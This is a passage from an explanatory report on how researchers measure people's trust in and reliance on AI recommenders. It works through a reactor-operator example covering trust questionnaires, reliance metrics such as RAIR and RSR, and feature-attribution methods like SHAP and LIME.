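Separate scores for trust and distrust fit the data better than a single score, although they still miss one of the targets for good fit. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues had found for words. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to average the five distrust items and the seven trust items separately, without reverse-scoring any.

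The paper gives another possible explanation for the two factors. People sometimes misread or skip negatively worded statements, which alone can make the negative items cluster together. The paper also gives a theoretical reason for separating trust from distrust. An operator who scores low on both probably doesn't know the system yet, whereas one who scores low on trust and high on distrust has usually had bad experiences with it. These operators need different kinds of help, but a single average may not distinguish between them.

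The scale's original development also had gaps. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, rates scales against development guidelines, and its reviewers found that Jian and colleagues' scale met six of thirteen criteria (46 per cent). Participants in the original study had judged single words, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements. Later work such as Scharowski and colleagues' fills part of this gap, but their participants watched videos and had nothing at stake, so the scale still needs testing with operators who are accountable for their decisions.

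Researchers often weaken the evidence for a questionnaire by rewording it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the original questionnaire, and they made a small change themselves, replacing "system" with "AI". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering a validated questionnaire can easily invalidate it.

### Körber's scale

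Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation scale, published in 2019, covers more of the reasons behind an operator's trust. Körber began with a model of six dimensions and 57 draft items, and the final version has 19 statements. They cover the system's competence and reliability, how understandable and predictable it is, the developers' intentions (such as whether they care about the user's well-being), the respondent's familiarity with similar systems, the respondent's attitude to automation in general, and trust itself.

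Respondents rate their agreement with each statement, and researchers reverse the scores for unfavourable ones before averaging. Scoring each dimension separately is more informative than calculating one total, because three of the statements are about automated systems in general. A total would mix an operator's general disposition to trust automation with what they have learned about this particular recommender.

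HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) gives Körber's scale a score of 62 per cent for meeting eight of thirteen criteria. Unlike Jian and colleagues, Körber defined trust and reported tests of reliability and validity. However, he added two items after the analysis, so the published evidence doesn't cover them.

Some of the statements can also give well-informed operators lower trust scores. Someone who knows that a recommender is right 95 per cent of the time should agree that it might make occasional errors, but agreeing makes them appear less trusting than an operator who wrongly believes that it never fails.

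### The i-THAu scale and short forms

The i-THAu scale is much less established. Its name appears to come from interactional trust, which Yosef Razin and Karen Feigh developed in *Toward Interactional Trust for Humans and Automation* (2019). They analyse the possible outcomes of an encounter between two parties to identify when one has to trust the other. This approach suits reactor operators because the outcome depends on both the advice and the operator's response. In *Hitting the Road* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, Razin and Feigh used factor analysis to validate a scale for trust in human-robot encounters. Before comparing an i-THAu score with one from a better-known scale, a reader should look for the exact items, the scoring rule and evidence that the scale works for the kind of system in question.

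Caution is useful with any trust questionnaire. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) describe too many overlapping concepts and uneven validation in the field. They also say that many researchers write their own questionnaires, which makes studies hard to compare.

An operator in a control room is unlikely to answer nineteen questions after every recommendation, so short forms are attractive. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested Jian and colleagues' scale across a range of AI applications and also validated a short form of it. Statistics from the full scale suggest why a few items may be enough. Researchers often report a questionnaire's internal consistency, meaning how closely the answers to its items agree, as Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form,

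α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation with each other. Scharowski and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.94 for the seven trust items, which implies an average correlation of about 0.69. Three items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.87, still above the 0.8 that Razin and Feigh recommend for a well-established scale. Razin and Feigh also think that average correlations above 0.5 may indicate redundancy. By that standard, the seven items partly ask the same thing several times, and a researcher could drop some of them at little cost. Dropping all the distrust items would be more costly, because their answers carry separate information.

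The shortest scales have one or two items. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a scale by Adams and colleagues with two questions, whether people trust a system and whether they are prepared to rely on it, and space for a free response. Scharowski and colleagues warn that single items are generally less suitable for measuring complex attitudes. But a free response, such as an operator's comment that "it went wrong twice after maintenance", may be more useful to an engineer than an average score.

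Respondents to Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, another questionnaire with a short form, estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be, for example, dependable. HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) lists the items, 40 in the full version and 14 in the short one. Researchers could compare these percentages with how often the system actually performs well, which they cannot do with a rating of 5 out of 7.

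### Measures often mistaken for trust

Studies of explanations often report several other questionnaire results alongside trust, or in place of it. The table separates them.

| Measure | Typical question | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with an explanation | Was the explanation clear and detailed enough? | Whether people like it and where it confuses them | Whether it is faithful, or whether the advice is correct |
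| Perceived usefulness and intention to use | Would this system help you do your job, and would you use it? | Whether people are likely to adopt the system | Whether they will accept a given recommendation, or should |
| Confidence | How sure are you of your decision? | How certain the person feels | Whether the decision is correct, or what made them certain |
| Workload, by NASA-TLX | How demanding was the task, and how hurried did you feel? | How much effort people think the task took | What the effort achieved |
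| Workload, by EEG | None; electrodes record electrical activity in the brain | Changes in mental effort during the task | Why the effort changed, or whether the person trusts the system |

Perceived usefulness and intention to use come from the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis introduced in the 1980s to predict whether people would adopt office software. In the model, people intend to use a system if they believe it will be easy to use and help them in their job. An operator might find a recommender useful because it draws attention to unusual readings, but distrust the actions it recommends. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) measured trust with Jian and colleagues' scale and acceptance with a separate questionnaire.

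"Confidence" may mean the operator's confidence in the recommender, which is close to trust, or confidence in their own ability or decision. Razin and Feigh note that asking separate questions about trust and self-confidence, following Lee and Moray's work, has become a popular two-item approach. Separate questions are useful because an operator may rarely use a recommender out of high self-confidence rather than distrust. An operator may also become more confident in a decision merely because the recommender agreed.

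NASA-TLX is a workload questionnaire, originally from aviation, in which people rate six aspects of a task, including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. In the "raw" version, researchers average the ratings without weighting them. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) used this version to compare two ways of providing data for manufacturing decisions. The researchers assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to either a dashboard or a conversational agent based on a large language model, and gave everyone three tasks of increasing complexity.

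The conversational agent reduced perceived workload overall and made people faster on the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface consistently made people more accurate, and participants did not prefer the conversational agent as the sole basis for later decisions. The lower workload therefore does not imply better decisions.

Figliè and colleagues also measured intended reliance, which is people's stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks, and distinguished it from actual reliance. They chose NASA-TLX partly so that they could compare their results with earlier studies, but they acknowledge recent criticism that researchers use it without being clear about what it measures. EEG avoids interrupting people with questions, and researchers have used it with air traffic controllers, but its readings are no easier to interpret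 as trust. A rise in mental effort could mean that the operator is checking the advice carefully or that the explanation is confusing.

### Calibration

Calibrated trust matches a recommender's real performance, so it need not be high. Suppose Ana's recommender is right 95 per cent of the time and Ben's is right 60 per cent of the time, and both operators score 5.5 out of 7 on Jian and colleagues' trust items. If they accept every recommendation, Ana will act on 5 wrong ones in every hundred and Ben on 40. Someone who saw only their questionnaires would wrongly conclude that the two recommenders were equally successful.

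A score of 5.5 does not correspond to any particular accuracy, so it cannot reveal by itself whether either of them trusts too much. Suppose a researcher also asks how often each recommender is right, and both answer 90 per cent. The difference between belief and performance is then

Ana: 90 − 95 = −5 percentage points
Ben: 90 − 60 = +30 percentage points

Ana slightly underestimates her recommender, while Ben greatly overestimates his. A new explanation that raised both trust scores to 6.5 might improve Ana's calibration but would worsen Ben's. An explanation that helped Ben see his recommender's weaknesses would lower his trust score. Scharowski and colleagues argue that people should actively distrust an untrustworthy system, and that research on explanations has paid too little attention to such distrust.

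Lee and See use the term resolution for how precisely people's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If operators across a company give good and bad recommenders nearly the same score, as Ana and Ben did, their trust has poor resolution. An average score for the whole company would not show this.

Even if Ben judged the AI's average accuracy correctly, he would not know which recommendations are wrong. In a more demanding test, he would estimate the chance that each recommendation is right, and the researcher would later compare his estimates with the outcomes. The method comes from weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. None of the six studies that Fike and colleagues reviewed used this kind of formal analysis. The test would also need many recommendations with known outcomes, and a reactor with one serious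 event a year cannot provide enough of them outside a simulator.

### When trust and behaviour come apart

Papenmeier and colleagues' tweet experiment showed that reported trust and behaviour can diverge. Fike and colleagues looked for a similar gap in decisions that involve risk or conflicting information. They searched one database in November 2025 and selected six studies. They conclude that falls in reported trust do not consistently lead to corresponding changes in reliance.

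This conclusion is based on limited evidence. Only one of the six studies, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. Fike and colleagues report that trust ratings fell in that study, but reliance fell less, and people continued to over-rely on the advice. Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024) varied the level of risk rather than the AI's accuracy, and found that risk affected stated trust more than actual reliance. The other four studies did not directly measure how behaviour changed after errors. Fike and colleagues describe their review as focused rather than comprehensive and recommend longer studies that record behaviour.

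Researchers also can't easily show that reliance fell less than trust, because a point on a seven-point trust scale doesn't correspond to a set number of accepted recommendations. Operators can be right to keep relying on a recommender they trust less. If they learn that its accuracy is 85 per cent rather than 95, their trust should fall. But if they would be right only 70 per cent of the time alone, and cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, they should continue to follow it. Continued reliance is a problem when the operator could have recognised the bad advice or done better without the recommender.

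In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or appropriate reliance from behaviour. They too argue that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway, as a reactor operator with two minutes and no better information easily could. Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, however, so this literature offers little evidence about experienced operators.

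### Why researchers still use questionnaires

Like questionnaire answers, behaviour can reflect things other than trust. An operator may accept advice because the plant's procedures require it, because a supervisor is watching, or because they had already decided on the same action, and the acceptance log will look the same in each case. Questionnaires are cheap, and an employer can give the same one to every shift at several plants and repeat it after a software update.

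Questionnaires can help explain why people stop using a recommender. Suppose two operators reject nearly all its advice. Their behaviour alone would not reveal that they have different reasons, but their answers could. One reports little understanding of why things happened, and the other doubts that the developers take operators' well-being seriously. A better explanation might help the first operator, but probably not the second, who suspects that management bought the system to cut jobs.

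Questionnaires are most useful where there is no ground truth, meaning no reliable record of which recommendations were correct. If nobody can establish whether a cut in the reactor's feed was necessary, a researcher cannot classify the operator's decision as appropriate reliance or over-reliance. The operator can still report being wary of the recommender and explain why. But researchers also need ground truth to assess calibration. Without it, a high trust score shows only that operators are willing to depend on the recommender, and engineers have to establish by other means, such as simulator trials with known faults, whether that trust is warranted.

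## How is reliance measured, and when is it appropriate?

Researchers measure reliance by looking at the decisions people make, and questionnaire answers predict it only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their trust and reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI's advice.

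*A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as following advice. People over-rely when they follow incorrect advice and under-rely when they don't follow correct advice. By this definition, a reactor operator who accepts a recommended 10 per cent cut in the feed is relying on the recommender, even if the operator had already decided on the same cut before the advice appeared. To find out whether advice made a difference, a researcher needs to know what the operator would have done without it.

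### One-step and two-step protocols

In a one-step protocol, people see the case and the advice together and decide once. In a two-step protocol, they decide, see the advice and then decide again. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, because one party advises and the other makes the final decision. At the reactor, the operator would look at the temperatures, enter "no cut", see the recommendation to cut by 10 per cent, and then confirm or change the entry.

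A one-step protocol shows how often people's decisions match the advice and, if the researcher knows the correct answers, how often people accept good and bad advice. Only a two-step protocol shows which decisions each person changed after seeing the advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give two reasons for recording the initial decision. The first is that without it, researchers cannot tell whether people accepted correct advice because they recognised it as correct or because they already agreed with it. The second is that an AI that leads someone to abandon the right answer is ethically different from one that fails to help someone who would have been wrong anyway. Accident investigators would want to know which had happened.

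Two-step protocols are now standard in this research. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used two or more steps and 4 used one, with some using both designs.

### The main measures

The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions in which the person's final answer matches the AI's advice. The switch fraction, which Yin and colleagues used in their speed-dating experiments, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. The two fractions are not comparable because their denominators differ.

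Weight of advice suits numerical decisions, such as how far to cut a feed. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) used it for estimates of applicants' chances of admission. The formula is

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the operator first favours a 4 per cent cut, sees advice to cut by 10 per cent and settles on 7 per cent, the weight of advice is (7 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the operator ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice.

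These three measures don't account for whether the advice was right, so they can't show whether people relied on it appropriately. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* also measures over-reliance as the share of incorrect AI suggestions after which the person's final decision was wrong, and under-reliance as the share of correct suggestions after which the final decision was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that account for a person's initial decision. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was initially wrong and the advice was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse.

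RAIR = initially wrong decisions corrected after right advice / all initially wrong decisions that met right advice

RSR = initially right decisions kept despite wrong advice / all initially right decisions that met wrong advice

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues use two scores because changing the recommender or its explanations may affect only one of them. In their experiment with 200 people, explanations raised RAIR but did not significantly change RSR, according to the summary by Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*.

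### A worked example

Suppose an operator in a simulator decides 100 times whether to cut the feed, first alone and then with advice. There are only two options, so whenever the operator and the recommender disagree, one of them is right.

| | Advice right (80 cases) | Advice wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator initially right | 56, and keeps all of them | 12, of which the operator keeps 3 and abandons 9 |
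| Operator initially wrong | 24, of which the operator corrects 15 | 8, and keeps all 8 errors |

The advice raises the operator's accuracy from 68 per cent (56 + 12) to 74 per cent (56 + 15 + 3), but the recommender alone would have scored 80 per cent.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Needs an initial decision? | Needs the correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | (56 + 15 + 9 + 8)/100 | 0.88 | No | No |
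| Switch fraction | (15 + 9)/36 | 0.67 | Yes | No |
| Over-reliance rate | (9 + 8)/20 | 0.85 | No | Yes |
| Under-reliance rate | 9/80 | 0.11 | No | Yes |
| RAIR | 15/24 | 0.625 | Yes | Yes |
| RSR | 3/12 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |

Accuracy rose by six percentage points, but RAIR and RSR show that the operator was no better at recognising good advice than someone choosing at random. When the operator and the recommender disagreed, the operator switched to the recommender's answer in 62.5 per cent of cases where it was right and 75 per cent where it was wrong. Accuracy rose only because the recommender was right in 24 of the 36 disagreements, so switching often corrected a mistake.

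A quick check is to add RAIR and RSR. The total is 1 if people switch equally often for right and wrong advice, and higher if they switch more often for right advice. Here it is 0.875, but with so few disagreements the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

A single score for appropriate reliance can also rise without people getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them distinguish correct advice from incorrect. In the simulator example, an operator who accepted the AI's advice at every disagreement would raise their accuracy from 74 to 80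 per cent, but their relative self-reliance (RSR) would fall to zero.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the literature, which they call traditional, appropriateness and dominance. The initial decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The table names each combination under each view, and the last column gives the number of cases from the simulator example.

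| Initial decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 9 |
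| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 3 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 56 |

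Researchers who take the traditional view consider only the advice and the final decision. The 56 cases in which everyone was right all along therefore count as appropriate reliance, even though the recommender contributed nothing to them.

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, who count only the four combinations in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. If both initially gave the same answer and the person kept it, it is impossible to establish objectively whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. If both were wrong and the person then found the right answer, Schemmer and colleagues regard that as collaboration rather than reliance.

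*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dominance view and illustrated it with four medical case studies. The view concerns how strongly a technology sways its users, and whether it sways them for better or worse. This explains the odd label "beneficial over-reliance", which covers people who gave up their own answer for the AI's and benefited.

Cabitza and colleagues measure dominance with odds ratios, which Casolin and colleagues set out as formulas. For automation bias, the ratio compares the odds of abandoning a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it. In the simulator example, with 100 cases in all, this is

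(9/91) / (3/97) ≈ 3.2

A value above 1 means that the advice tends to mislead people who were right. The corresponding ratio for "detrimental algorithmic aversion" compares the 9 errors the operator kept despite right advice with the 15 they corrected:

(9/91) / (15/85) ≈ 0.56

A value below 1 means that people accept corrections more often than they refuse them. The recommender therefore strongly influenced this operator in both directions. RAIR and RSR contain almost the same information, since the simple ratios 9/3 and 9/15 give 3 and 0.6.

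The more important disagreement between the views is over the eight cases in which the operator and the recommender were both wrong. These cases make up nearly half of the over-reliance under the traditional view, but RAIR and RSR exclude them. Excluding them makes sense for a psychologist who wants to isolate the influence of advice, but in safety-critical work they may be the most dangerous cases, because an operator who makes a mistake and then sees a recommendation that agrees with it has little reason to keep looking. A study could report excellent RAIR and RSR without mentioning any shared errors, so researchers who study operators should report these errors separately.

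### How researchers use these measures

The review by Raees and Papangelis shows that researchers have not settled on how to measure reliance. They searched two databases for work published since 2018 and narrowed 729 results to 22 papers. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The most common measure was final accuracy, used in 16 papers. Thirteen of the 22 reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, an imbalance that Raees and Papangelis criticise.

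Papers that use the same name for a measure may still calculate it differently. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right decisions changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by the number of initial disagreements. For the simulator operator this is 9/36, or 25 per cent. The definition in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* gives 85 per cent for the same operator. Anyone comparing two published over-reliance rates needs to check the denominators first.

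Nearly all the participants were novices, and the tasks were very different from control-room work. They included judging hotel reviews, identifying birds and solving mazes, and only a few involved critical decisions such as medical diagnosis or prescribing drugs. Seven experiments simulated the AI instead of using a working model. Most measured reliance in one-off sessions, so they provide little evidence about how an operator's reliance changes over months with the same recommender.

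### The decision-theoretic objection

Most of these measures score a decision by whether it turned out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this can lead to contradictions. The simulator operator, for example, did better with advice than alone but worse than the recommender would have done by itself, which suggests they should have followed the advice more. Yet they accepted 17 of the 20 wrong recommendations, which suggests they should have followed it less.

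Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. For the simulator operator this is 24/36, or 0.67, the same as the switch fraction. A person over-relies if their reliance level is higher than an ideal decision-maker's would be with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower. So a person who follows a reliable recommender when it happens to be wrong has not necessarily over-relied.

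The framework uses four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the human.
- The benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the two answers in each case.
- The constrained benchmark is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but chooses the best cases in which to do it.
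- The observed score is what the person achieved.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the observed score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline to compare experiments.

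If the simulator's instruments contain enough information to identify every wrong recommendation, an ideal decision-maker would pick the right answer in all 36 disagreements and score 56 + 36 = 92. They would follow the recommender in 24 of those disagreements, as often as the real operator did, so the reliance loss is zero and the 18-point shortfall is all discrimination loss. Urging this operator to trust the recommender more or less would not fix the problem, because they need help recognising when it is wrong.

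Now suppose that nothing in the control room distinguishes the wrong recommendations from the right ones. The best policy is to follow the recommender every time, which scores 80. Following it in a random 24 of the 36 disagreements would, on average, give the right answer in 20 of the 36 and a score of 76. The operator lost four points by following the advice too rarely and the other two through bad luck, since no skill could have helped. The same behaviour is therefore an ideal level of reliance in one control room and under-reliance in the other.

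Schemmer and colleagues similarly distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn, from random errors. Judging each recommendation separately is worthwhile only when some errors are systematic. An operator told to "check every recommendation carefully" also needs a basis for judging whether a recommendation is wrong.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from earlier experiments to show the value of measuring how often people follow an AI separately from whether they follow it on the right questions. In one experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test. With the AI's help they did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed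 the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance only a little, and that following it on the wrong questions lowered it more.

Another reanalysis covered an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deceptive hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at the task than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering their judgments as well as the AI's. Such an experiment can hardly show people and AI doing better together than either does alone, whichever explanation the people receive.

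The framework's benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different, because a researcher has to estimate how much the available information reveals. Guo and colleagues' main estimate is an upper bound, which assumes an ideal decision-maker could have known the correct answer in each unique case. This probably exaggerates the discrimination loss, because some errors may have been impossible to foresee. Their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together. The framework also assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not yet cover an operator who changes a 10 per cent cut to 7 per cent.

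### Rare failures and unequal costs

All of these measures are harder to use in safety-critical work, especially RSR when failures are rare. Researchers can calculate RSR only from cases in which the recommender was wrong and the operator was initially right. If the recommender is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the operator is initially right in 60 per cent of those cases, 1,000 decisions provide about six usable cases. Even with the 12 cases in the simulator example, the RSR of 0.25 is very uncertain. If the cases are independent, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.57, so the operator might almost never resist bad advice or might resist it more than half the time.

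A simulator can produce more failures, but people who see a wrong recommendation every few minutes are likely to check more carefully than people who see one a year. An RSR measured in the simulator may therefore be higher than it would be on an ordinary night shift.

RAIR and RSR also give every error the same weight. At the reactor, a miss means failing to cut the feed when the temperature is about to run away, and a false alarm means cutting it for nothing. Suppose a miss costs 50 times as much as an unnecessary cut, and that a timely cut prevents the whole loss. If p is the probability that the cut is needed, making it is worthwhile when

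50p > 1 − p

which holds for any p above about 2 per cent. An operator should therefore follow a recommender whose advice to cut is right only one time in ten. Following it ten times costs nine unnecessary cuts, while ignoring it costs as much as 50.

If this operator would never have cut the feed without advice, their RSR for those ten decisions is zero, because they abandoned nine right answers to follow wrong advice, even though they followed the best policy. Guo and colleagues' framework can handle such cases because the researcher chooses how to score each outcome, and can weight a miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. The plant would first have to agree on that number, which is a decision about safety and money rather than statistics.

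### No known right answer

Without ground truth, researchers cannot calculate over-reliance, under-reliance, RAIR or RSR, and can measure only agreement, switching and weight of advice. These are also the easiest measures for a company to collect, and a manager may mistake a high acceptance rate for proof that the recommender works. The simulator operator's final decisions agreed with the advice 88 per cent of the time, but 17 of the decisions that agreed were wrong.

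An employer could ask experienced operators to review a sample of past decisions using only the information that was on the screen at the time. Although their verdicts would not be ground truth, these reviewers could judge whether following the advice was reasonable given what the operator could know, which is the question Guo and colleagues consider important.

Part of a recommender's value may not show up in even perfect records. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticises research on AI for clinicians for judging systems by trust, reliance, acceptance or performance on a task that matches the AI's training, since an AI can help clinicians in other ways. The same applies in a control room, where advice to cut the feed might lead an operator to notice that the coolant flow is falling and open a stuck valve instead. This would count as a rejection on every measure above, and might count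 as under-reliance on some.

### An initial decision that normal work never asks for

Operators do not normally enter a decision before seeing the advice, and with two minutes before a shutdown, they may not have time to decide twice. Asking for an initial decision may also change the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. Some designers ask for one to make people think for themselves, which is a form of what researchers call cognitive forcing.

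Guo and colleagues' third reanalysis provides some evidence of such a change. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and saw the AI's prediction either from the start or only after making their own. Those who predicted first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. An experiment that has people decide before seeing the advice may therefore make reliance look better than it would be when a screen shows the advice immediately.

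Committing to an answer can also make people cling to it. *Under what influence* (Cabitza, 2026) found substantial self-anchoring, a pull towards one's own first judgement, in decisions about MRI scans. It also reports that measures of influence revealed differences that agreement scores had missed. The best order of work may vary with the task. Cabitza and Campagner compared several human-AI protocols in four medical tasks, and none was best in all four.

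Researchers can avoid asking for an initial decision by using a comparison group. They give all operators the same cases, but randomly assign some to decide without advice and others to see the advice before making their only decision. If the groups resembled the simulator operator, those without advice would be right in 12 of the 20 cases where the recommender was wrong, and those with advice in only 3. The difference would measure the harm done by bad advice under normal working conditions, but wouldn't identify which operators it had misled. The method requires ground truth and enough operators for two groups, which a single plant may not have.

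## How do the main explanation methods work, and what can a non-expert read from them?

An operator who changes a decision after reading an explanation may have understood or misread it, and measures of reliance do not distinguish between the two. To do that, a researcher needs to know what the explanation method calculates and which conclusions follow from the result. A small invented model can show this for the main methods.

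The plant-alarm model takes a reactor's pressure and temperature and classifies each as normal or high. It converts them into a risk score, and the alarm sounds when the score reaches 50.

| | Temperature normal | Temperature high |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure normal | 10 | 20 |
| Pressure high | 30 | 60 |

This evening both readings are high, so the score is 60 and the alarm sounds. High pressure alone would have added 20 points to the normal score of 10, and high temperature alone would have added 10. Together they add 50. The extra 20 points come from the combination of the two readings, and this interaction causes several of the difficulties described below.

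Each method answers a particular question about the alarm.

| Operator's question | Method | Answer for this alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it sound? | Feature attribution | Pressure contributed 30 points and temperature 20 |
| Which part of the record mattered? | Heatmap | The last six minutes of the pressure trace |
| Why is there an alarm rather than no alarm? | Counterfactual | Either reading at normal would have meant no alarm |
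| What if the temperature changed? | What-if curve | At normal temperature the score would be 30 |
| Has this happened before? | Similar past case | Yes, in March, when a coolant valve had stuck |
| When does it sound? | Short rule | When both readings are high |
| Why, in a few words? | One-sentence reason | "Pressure and temperature are both high" |
| How sure is the model? | Confidence display | "80 per cent" |

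### Feature attribution: SHAP and LIME

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, which researchers call features. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from a reference case, in this example one where both readings are normal, and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. It repeats this in every possible order and averages the change each input makes to the output.

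| Order | Pressure adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Temperature first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

The two values add up to 50, the full rise from 10 to 60. Shapley's rule splits the 20 extra points equally, so each reading gets 10 on top of what it adds alone.

Many people find this kind of division natural. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports a study in which 34 online workers divided a 60-point rise in the output of a small disease-risk model between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is what SHAP gives for that model. But people who find the division fair may still draw the wrong conclusions from it.

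LIME, another common method, makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies that are closer to the original case count for more. If all four combinations of readings count equally, the best fit for the plant alarm is

score ≈ 5 + 30 (if pressure is high) + 20 (if temperature is high)

The weights match the Shapley values here, though in a model with more inputs they need not. The formula is 5 points out for every combination, because a simple sum cannot reproduce the extra effect of both readings being high. If LIME uses only the copies that differ from this evening's case in at most one reading, the fit becomes

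score = −10 + 40 (if pressure is high) + 30 (if temperature is high)

Although the model and the readings are the same, pressure's share has risen from 30 to 40 because a different set of copies counts as close.

SHAP involves similar choices. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution depends on assumptions that users rarely see, including the reference case and what it means for an input to be absent. The table applies three such choices to this evening's alarm.

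| Reference | Starting score | Pressure | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings normal | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Pressure high and temperature normal, as in a plant that usually runs at high pressure | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Past records in which both readings were always high together (one time in ten) or normal together | 15 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

In the last row, the method infers a missing reading from the other one. Since either reading is enough to infer the other, the method gives them equal credit. All three rows are correct answers to slightly different questions, but an operator who sees only "pressure: 0" could conclude that the pressure is harmless.

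Attribution methods also disagree with each other in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both methods rank the inputs in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

People often misread an input's share as the amount the score would drop without that input. At normal temperature, the table of scores gives 30, but an operator who subtracts temperature's share of 20 would expect 40. If the alarm threshold were 35, that operator would wrongly expect the alarm to continue.

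Readers also mistake attributions for causes in the world. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) gives the example of a model that rates a job seeker's risk of long-term unemployment as high partly because they are over 55. The age group raised the model's score, but this does not show that age causes unemployment. At the reactor, the pressure may be high only because the contents are hot, so pressure can have the largest share without being the original cause of the problem. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, some participants assumed that attributions showed causes, and some treated the inputs as independent of one another.

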